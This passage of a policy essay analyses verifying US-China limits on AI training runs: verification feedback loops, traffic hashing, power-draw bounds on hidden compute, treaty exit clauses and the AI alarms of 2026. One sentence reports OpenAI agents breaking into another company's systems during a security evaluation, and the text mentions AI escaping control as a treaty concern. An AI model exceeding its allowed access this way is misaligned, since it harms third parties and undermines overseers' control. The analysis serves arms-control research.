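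These signs reveal motives, and someone with a bad motive can still be right. Teller opposed a ban, but he was correct that an American scientific panel had ignored deliberate evasion when it judged a ban feasible in 1958, and officials would still have had to address that objection.

A senator might ask for a verification system with a 95 per cent chance of finding any undeclared training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a month. That standard may be too demanding, but engineers could test a system against it. No test could satisfy a senator who asked for proof that China had no hidden data centre.

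### Daley's feedback loop

Daley builds his argument around a demanding reference case, the advance declaration of large training runs mentioned earlier. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not alter without being detected. A jointly run office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

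Governments would still have to decide the smallest hidden training run the office must catch, how reliably it must do so, and how soon. Speed matters because governments get no warning if the office discovers a violation only after a laboratory has copied the finished model.

Daley thinks the answers could become harder to agree on as talks proceed. With some invented details, the loop might run like this:

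1. Beijing fears that records of chip use will reveal more than compliance, so it offers only monthly totals.
2. The totals leave doubt, because a laboratory could hide part of a forbidden run among its permitted work.
3. Opponents in Washington use the doubt to call the deal unverifiable, and its supporters ask for hourly records to save it.
4. Hourly records would show when a laboratory starts its experiments and how often its chips fail, so Beijing becomes more afraid of spying and restricts access again.

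Better AI could speed up the loop by finding more secrets, as well as more hidden runs, in the same monthly totals. Beijing might then withdraw data it once considered safe to share. Egel and Vaynman support the third step in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021), warning that domestic pressure for more openness than compliance requires can undermine a whole deal.

Nobody has observed this loop in AI talks, because no government has proposed such checks. The test-ban dispute fits it only partly. Soviet fear of spying kept the inspection quota low, and opponents exploited the remaining doubt. But American demands fell from 20 inspections to seven as the instruments improved, so the talks stalled but the dispute did not keep getting worse. Daley's loop is a plausible danger, especially when AI is changing quickly, but it is not inevitable.

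### Checks that reveal only the answer

Daley wants to slow the loop with monitoring that tells the rival only whether the host is complying, and that lets the host confirm what information has left the site. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says this work does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also addresses part of the problem. It proposes recording a hash of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The operator could later show that its declared work matched the hashes, without either country having to trust the other's chips.

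A verifier could then repeat a sample of that work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a verifier can reproduce a model's declared computations exactly if the operator records a few settings, such as how many requests the chip handled together. The verifier can do this on an ordinary processor, using software that imitates the chip's rounding. Requiring an exact match makes it harder for a cheating operator to blame small discrepancies on the hardware, but someone still has to run the secret model in a place that both sides trust.

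*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a record of training that outsiders could easily check while learning little about the data. The design relies on a trusted verifier who has the model's full starting state, and two rival governments may not be able to agree on who that should be.

Power readings reveal less than code, but they are also weaker evidence of compliance. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation the readings could fail to rule out, as a share of a machine's declared capacity. In the worst case in tests on Nvidia A100 chips, the readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of declared capacity. A deliberate evasion schedule hid at least 41 per cent. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier repeat the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

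The worst figure is nearly twenty times the best because the two rest on different assumptions about the cheating and the checks. In a Senate hearing, a supporter could accurately quote 5.9 per cent and an opponent 116 per cent. Even 5.9 per cent could be too much, because across ten data centres like the one in the earlier example, it would allow a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations over a year if the operator could spread the work between them.

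These methods also work only at sites that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips if a state tries to conceal them. At the rate in the earlier example, 100,000 chips could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing secrets. That may happen first at declared data centres, but it would not settle doubts about undeclared ones.

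### Joint tests and agreed error rates

Daley also proposes that the two countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976. Long before governments agreed on a ban, the group was developing and testing ideas that became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty.

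The 1958 meeting is a less encouraging precedent. Its experts agreed on a monitoring network, but by late 1959 American and British officials wanted to reopen the question because new data seemed to show the experts had been too optimistic. Burr and Montford say the new data was wrong. Joint work therefore needs to continue as evidence changes, and an AI version would have to move much faster than the Group of Scientific Experts did. Egel and Vaynman report that later joint experiments changed American and Soviet views of what their instruments could measure.

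Agreeing on acceptable error rates in advance could limit later arguments. Suppose that inspectors check 100 data centres every month and the system raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks, or about 12 times a year. If one site cheats and the system has a 90 per cent chance of catching it during the year, about one alarm in 14 will be genuine. Each false alarm could lead to a demand for access, the same trouble that unidentified earthquakes caused in 1963.

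The two governments could reduce false alarms by making the verification system less sensitive, but it would then miss more cheating. If they agreed in advance on acceptable rates for both errors, they would be less likely to treat an ordinary false alarm as a crisis. Tests on honest operators do not show how well the system would detect a state that is trying to fool it. Daley suggests that a trusted panel test the system against agreed methods of cheating and publish the results without revealing how to use those methods. Senators and generals could still decide that the results are not good enough.

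### Whether a compute threshold can last

The reference case measures training computation because a large run is visible and happens before anyone can use the finished model. But any such threshold becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. Suppose that the computation needed for the same ability falls to a third each year (an invented rate):

| Years after signing | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed to finish in 58 days |
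|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 50,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,900 |

Within a year, a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss models that it once covered. The two countries could lower it, but by the second year they would be looking for sites with fewer than 10,000 chips, which are much harder to find. Underground nuclear tests gradually became easier to detect as instruments improved, whereas AI monitoring would have to improve each year just to stay as useful as it was at signing.

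A training-compute threshold would stay useful longer as a warning than as a limit. If leading developers keep training with more compute, their newest models will cross a fixed threshold, even if it misses copies of older models that were trained with less. But Daley notes that a model can also gain abilities by computing for longer when it answers, without more training. He therefore treats training compute as a near-term indicator that governments will have to update.

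NIPP (2026) objects that AI is a general-purpose capability, so the usual method of counting and capping weapons does not fit it. This is a strong argument against a permanent ceiling on operations but a weaker one against requiring declarations of large runs, because declarations can be useful without capturing everything that matters about AI.

Every change to the threshold would also reopen the question of how much verification is enough. A lower threshold would cover more companies and expose more secrets, and opponents who lost the first vote would get another chance. The two governments could agree on a schedule of reductions at signing, but they would have to guess how quickly training will become more efficient. They could instead let a joint technical body adjust the threshold, if Congress and the Party leadership were willing to give a rival's experts a say in which domestic companies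 had to report.

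## How political change and shocks alter what states accept

Governments decide how much verification they need partly by estimating how much a rival wants to cheat, and a change of leader in the rival state can suddenly make that estimate unreliable. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that such changes make arms control more likely, even when nobody knows whether the new leader is better or worse than the old one.

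Vaynman argues that states often have no reason to sign an agreement when they are certain what a rival will do, although political scientists usually associate uncertainty with wars and failed negotiations. If a state is sure that its rival will hold back, an informal understanding is enough, and monitoring would only add burdens. If it is sure that the rival will cheat, no agreement is worth having.

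A change of leader, a cabinet reshuffle or mass protests in a rival country can make both trusting and suspicious states less sure of the rival's intentions. The trusting state hedges by turning its informal understanding into a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. The suspicious state risks an agreement it would have refused before, but only with intensive monitoring.

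In a simplified example with invented values, restraint by both sides is worth 10 to a state, and carrying on without restraint is worth 0. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 under an informal understanding, 5 under light monitoring, and nothing under intensive monitoring, which detects the cheating in time. Light monitoring itself lowers the value to the state by 2, and intensive monitoring lowers it by 4, including the harm from the secrets it exposes.

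| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6.5 | 5 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | Lightly monitored deal |
| 55% | −6.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | Intensively monitored deal |
| 90% | −17 | −5.5 | −3 | No deal |

A state hedges when its estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat rises from 10 to 30 per cent. A state whose estimate falls from 90 to 55 per cent takes a risk, even though it still thinks its rival is more likely to cheat than not. But a fall from 90 to 70 per cent would change nothing, because a deal with even intensive monitoring would still leave the state worse off than no deal.

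### What the agreements since 1713 show

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. In the dissertation that became the book, Vaynman (2014) tested the theory on agreements from 1816 to 2007. With other influences controlled for, leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. The amount of monitoring also depended on the two states' past relations, as the theory predicts.

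These are average effects, and treaties are rare, so most upheavals still pass without one. The agreements are also varied, and include the Treaty of Versailles. The winners of the First World War imposed it on Germany, so it is a poor guide to bargaining between two nuclear powers.

Vaynman's main case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. On 10 September that year, Reagan's top officials brought him a list of unsettled issues, the most important of which was how much verification to demand. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

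Soviet leaders also had doubts. In memos from late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers tried to work out how Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republicans' midterm losses would affect American policy. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably helped them reach it.

This explains why Washington was willing to try an agreement with a government it distrusted, which the X-ray machine at the missile factory does not explain. But the Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, and neither change led to a treaty. Gorbachev made real changes to Soviet policy, so it is hard to separate the effect of American uncertainty from the effect of better Soviet offers.

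The book's example of hedging is the Lahore Declaration of February 1999. Vaynman writes that India and Pakistan had both changed governments after several years of slightly better relations. They agreed to measures such as notifying each other of missile tests, without inspections. This light agreement did not prevent them from fighting in the mountains of Kargil within months, though they signed another, on nuclear accidents, in 2007.

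### Which path fits Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are on the suspicious path for limits on training runs or military software. Many American officials expect China to cheat or hide its activities. After New START expired, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw complained at the Hudson Institute that China offered almost no transparency about its nuclear forces. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach 2026) describes a shortage of ways to reduce nuclear risk between the two countries, so they have few informal habits of restraint that an agreement could formalize. If Vaynman is right, they will either accept intensive verification of such limits or sign no limits at all.

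The 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons fits the hedging path better, because it put on record what each government was already doing. But a hedge in Vaynman's sense includes some exchange of information, which the pledge lacks.

It is less clear that either side is uncertain in the way the theory requires. In her endorsement of the book, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, advised Washington, Moscow and Beijing to look for openings in times of rapid change "like today". The 2026 midterms resemble those of 1986, when a second-term Republican president's party also lost the Senate, and a Chinese analyst could now write much the same memo as Gorbachev's advisers did. But a new Congress does not change who negotiates, and Trump is well known to dislike guardrails. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see Washington's shifting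 politics, new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the improvement in relations.

In China, the Party Congress due in autumn 2027 will choose the leadership for the next five years. If Xi stays on, Americans will learn little that changes their view of Beijing, even though turnover in the Politburo and the military command would count as upheaval in Vaynman's terms. The purge of senior officers in 2025 left foreigners unsure who has influence over Xi, which is a separate question from whether China would keep an agreement.

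The US election in November 2028 should create more uncertainty, because Trump cannot run again. By this theory, the best chance of a verified limit may come in 2029. But *Same as the Old Boss?*, a study of strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007, found that disputes were more likely to escalate early in the tenure of democratic leaders with no ties to their predecessor's supporters and of autocrats who inherited their predecessor's supporters. A Democratic president in 2029 would be in the first group, and a successor whom Xi had groomed would be in the second.

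Political upheaval at home can also make a negotiator more cautious. A president who cannot predict what next year's Senate would approve has less reason to spend months bargaining over inspections.

### How expected reversal lowers the value of opening up

The Iran nuclear deal supports Vaynman's theory but also shows its main limitation, which is that political change can also end an agreement. Iran elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, in 2013, and agreed to an interim deal that year and to extensive inspections in 2015. The United States elected Donald Trump in 2016, and he withdrew from the deal in 2018.

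Secretary of State John Kerry thought future presidents were unlikely to "turn around and just nullify" the Iran nuclear deal. CSBA's *The Next President Can Torch Obama's Iran Deal* disagreed, citing at least three recent cases in which a new president had annulled a landmark agreement. Trump left the deal in 2018. According to Inkstick's *The Leftovers Part I*, agreements less formal than treaties now face an "increasingly murky future" when administrations change.

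Iran kept to the main limits of the nuclear deal for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them. In June 2025 the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, which international inspectors had visited for years. American intelligence had known about both sites before the deal, so the inspections did not reveal their locations. A Chinese general could still take the episode as a warning about letting inspectors in.

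Suppose that a limit on AI is worth 1 a year to China for ten years, and that opening its data centres costs 4 straight away in exposed secrets. The agreement starts in January 2027, and a new American president takes office two years later. If r is the chance that the new president abandons it, the agreement is worth

2 + 8(1 − r) − 4 = 6 − 8r

to China, which should therefore sign if r is below 0.75. But China cannot take its secrets back. If the United States could use them to do a further 3 of damage once the agreement had ended, the value would fall to 6 − 11r, and China should sign only if r is below about 0.55. A hotline that exposed nothing would be worth having even if it lasted only two years.

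American companies would likewise be slow to reveal their methods if they expected Beijing to expel the inspectors after the next arms sale to Taiwan.

States may still reach a deal when they expect a change of government. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) models talks in which one government may lose an election and any existing agreement becomes the starting point for later bargaining. A government that fears a more hostile successor might therefore settle early, to leave that successor with something harder to undo. China might also settle early if it expected the next US president to be tougher than Trump.

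New START shows that a treaty can survive several changes of president. It lasted through the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. It expired on 5 February 2026, according to IGCC's *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?* (2026), without any president having to withdraw from it. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep its main limits for another year, and Trump told an interviewer in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires," according to the Quincy Institute. By then the treaty had lost much of its value, because inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

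### Exit and relaxation clauses

States often deal with uncertainty by giving agreements an end date. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested this on a random sample of agreements and found that fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was greater. With a fixed term, a government with doubts can let the agreement expire instead of publicly withdrawing.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) considers how a ceiling on training computation should end. It reviews eight earlier agreements or sets of agreements and finds that none named specific conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

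| Agreement | Planned length | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left, but the Soviet Union cheated in secret |
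| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Finke's proposal | Five years, plus up to two | Four months | – |

Under Finke's proposal, the United States, its NATO allies and China would accept the ceiling for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions, which are tests the world must pass before the ceiling rises. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the ceiling for two years or let it end.

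A clause that relaxes a limit once some condition is met could make it easier to win support for the limit in Washington, since a president could describe it as temporary. But every condition has a weakness. An absence of serious AI incidents would be easy to check, but somebody who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. A fixed end date requires no judgement, but it gives companies a reason to spend the final year preparing to expand quickly once the limit ends.

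Neither side could loosen the ceiling alone, because both would have to agree on the conditions, but either could end it after five years by refusing every proposal and extension. A country that expected to be ahead by then would have a reason to refuse.

Finke would also let a state withdraw after "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. The paper bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly gets enough chips to catch up, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Roughly 70 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey required longer notice.

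The warning time looks shorter still if China or the United States leaves, since either would already have the chips. In the earlier example, a very large training run took 58 days, so the other side would have about six months between the notice and a finished model, compared with the two years Japan's rivals had. States also disagree about what counts as an extraordinary event, and many still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

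States that can easily leave a treaty may still be tempted to cheat on it. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice, but it stayed in and broke the rules.

### What changed after the Cuban Missile Crisis

A frightening event can change what states accept even if neither government changes. It makes having no deal look worse, so even a leader who expects to win a race may then prefer a limit. In the first example in this section, if the value of having no deal fell from 0 to −4, an intensively monitored deal would be worth signing even with a rival who was 90 per cent likely to cheat.

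Finke cites Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to pass through embassies, and Moscow read some of them out on the radio to save time. Eight months later, the two governments signed the hotline agreement. There is a good case that the crisis led to the agreement, because a hotline addressed the delays both leaders had just experienced. But Schelling and others had suggested a direct line before 1962, so the crisis gave political support to an existing idea.

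The crisis did much less to make inspections acceptable. Less than four months later, the two governments still disagreed on the inspection quota for a nuclear test ban, and that summer they settled for a ban that required no inspectors. Khrushchev was still unwilling to let foreign inspectors in, although fear of war had made both sides more willing to talk.

The crisis also gave Moscow a reason to arm. Vasily Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister involved in the test-ban dispute, reportedly told an American official that the Soviet Union would never let this happen to it again. The Soviet Union then built many more missiles, although it had planned part of this build-up before the crisis.

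### The AI alarms of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The next month, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, and Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. That subject fits the alarm over Mythos, but they had agreed on Trump's visit the previous autumn, and Beijing had wanted an AI dialogue for some time.

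In July, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents. The break-in may have made such a channel seem more urgent, but in May Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had already proposed a way to communicate about incidents. ABC News partly credits AI executives who called for caution in September with creating the conditions for the agreement.

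None of this persuaded Trump to support new guardrails. Sarah Kreps, one of the researchers behind the treaty-approval model described earlier, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they see in AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

The latest alarm concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects data and proves who sent it. On 2 December, US security agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate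 encryption upgrade after private warnings*). As of 5 December, there was no public sign that the disclosure had affected the talks with China.

A flaw in a rival's encryption is most useful while the rival does not know about it, so intelligence agencies would probably object to reporting such a discovery through the new channel. The discoveries could also affect verification, because chips that report their location and data centres that record their traffic would rely on cryptography. The agencies have not named the affected systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether those verification methods are at risk.

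### Incidents that make rivals more hostile

An incident can also make a state more suspicious of its rival. In the first example, if a cyberattack raised the estimated chance of Chinese cheating from 55 to 70 per cent, a deal that had been just worth signing would no longer be worth it.

Bessent argued that the American lead protects against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. The attacks might equally have been a reason to cooperate, since criminals anywhere can download a Chinese model and use it against Chinese banks too. But once an American official describes the danger as Chinese, limiting American AI sounds like disarming in front of an attacker.

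The balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 had a similar effect. It harmed nobody, but Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing that was meant to steady relations, and did not go until June.

Leaders can sometimes keep an incident out of talks. Before the Shenzhen summit, Washington was dealing with spying allegations involving a former head of Nvidia and a Chinese national, and Bessent said the matter did not come up between Trump and Xi. They would find it harder to ignore an AI system that shut down a power grid. Officials in the affected country would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack, and the two governments have not agreed on how to investigate jointly.
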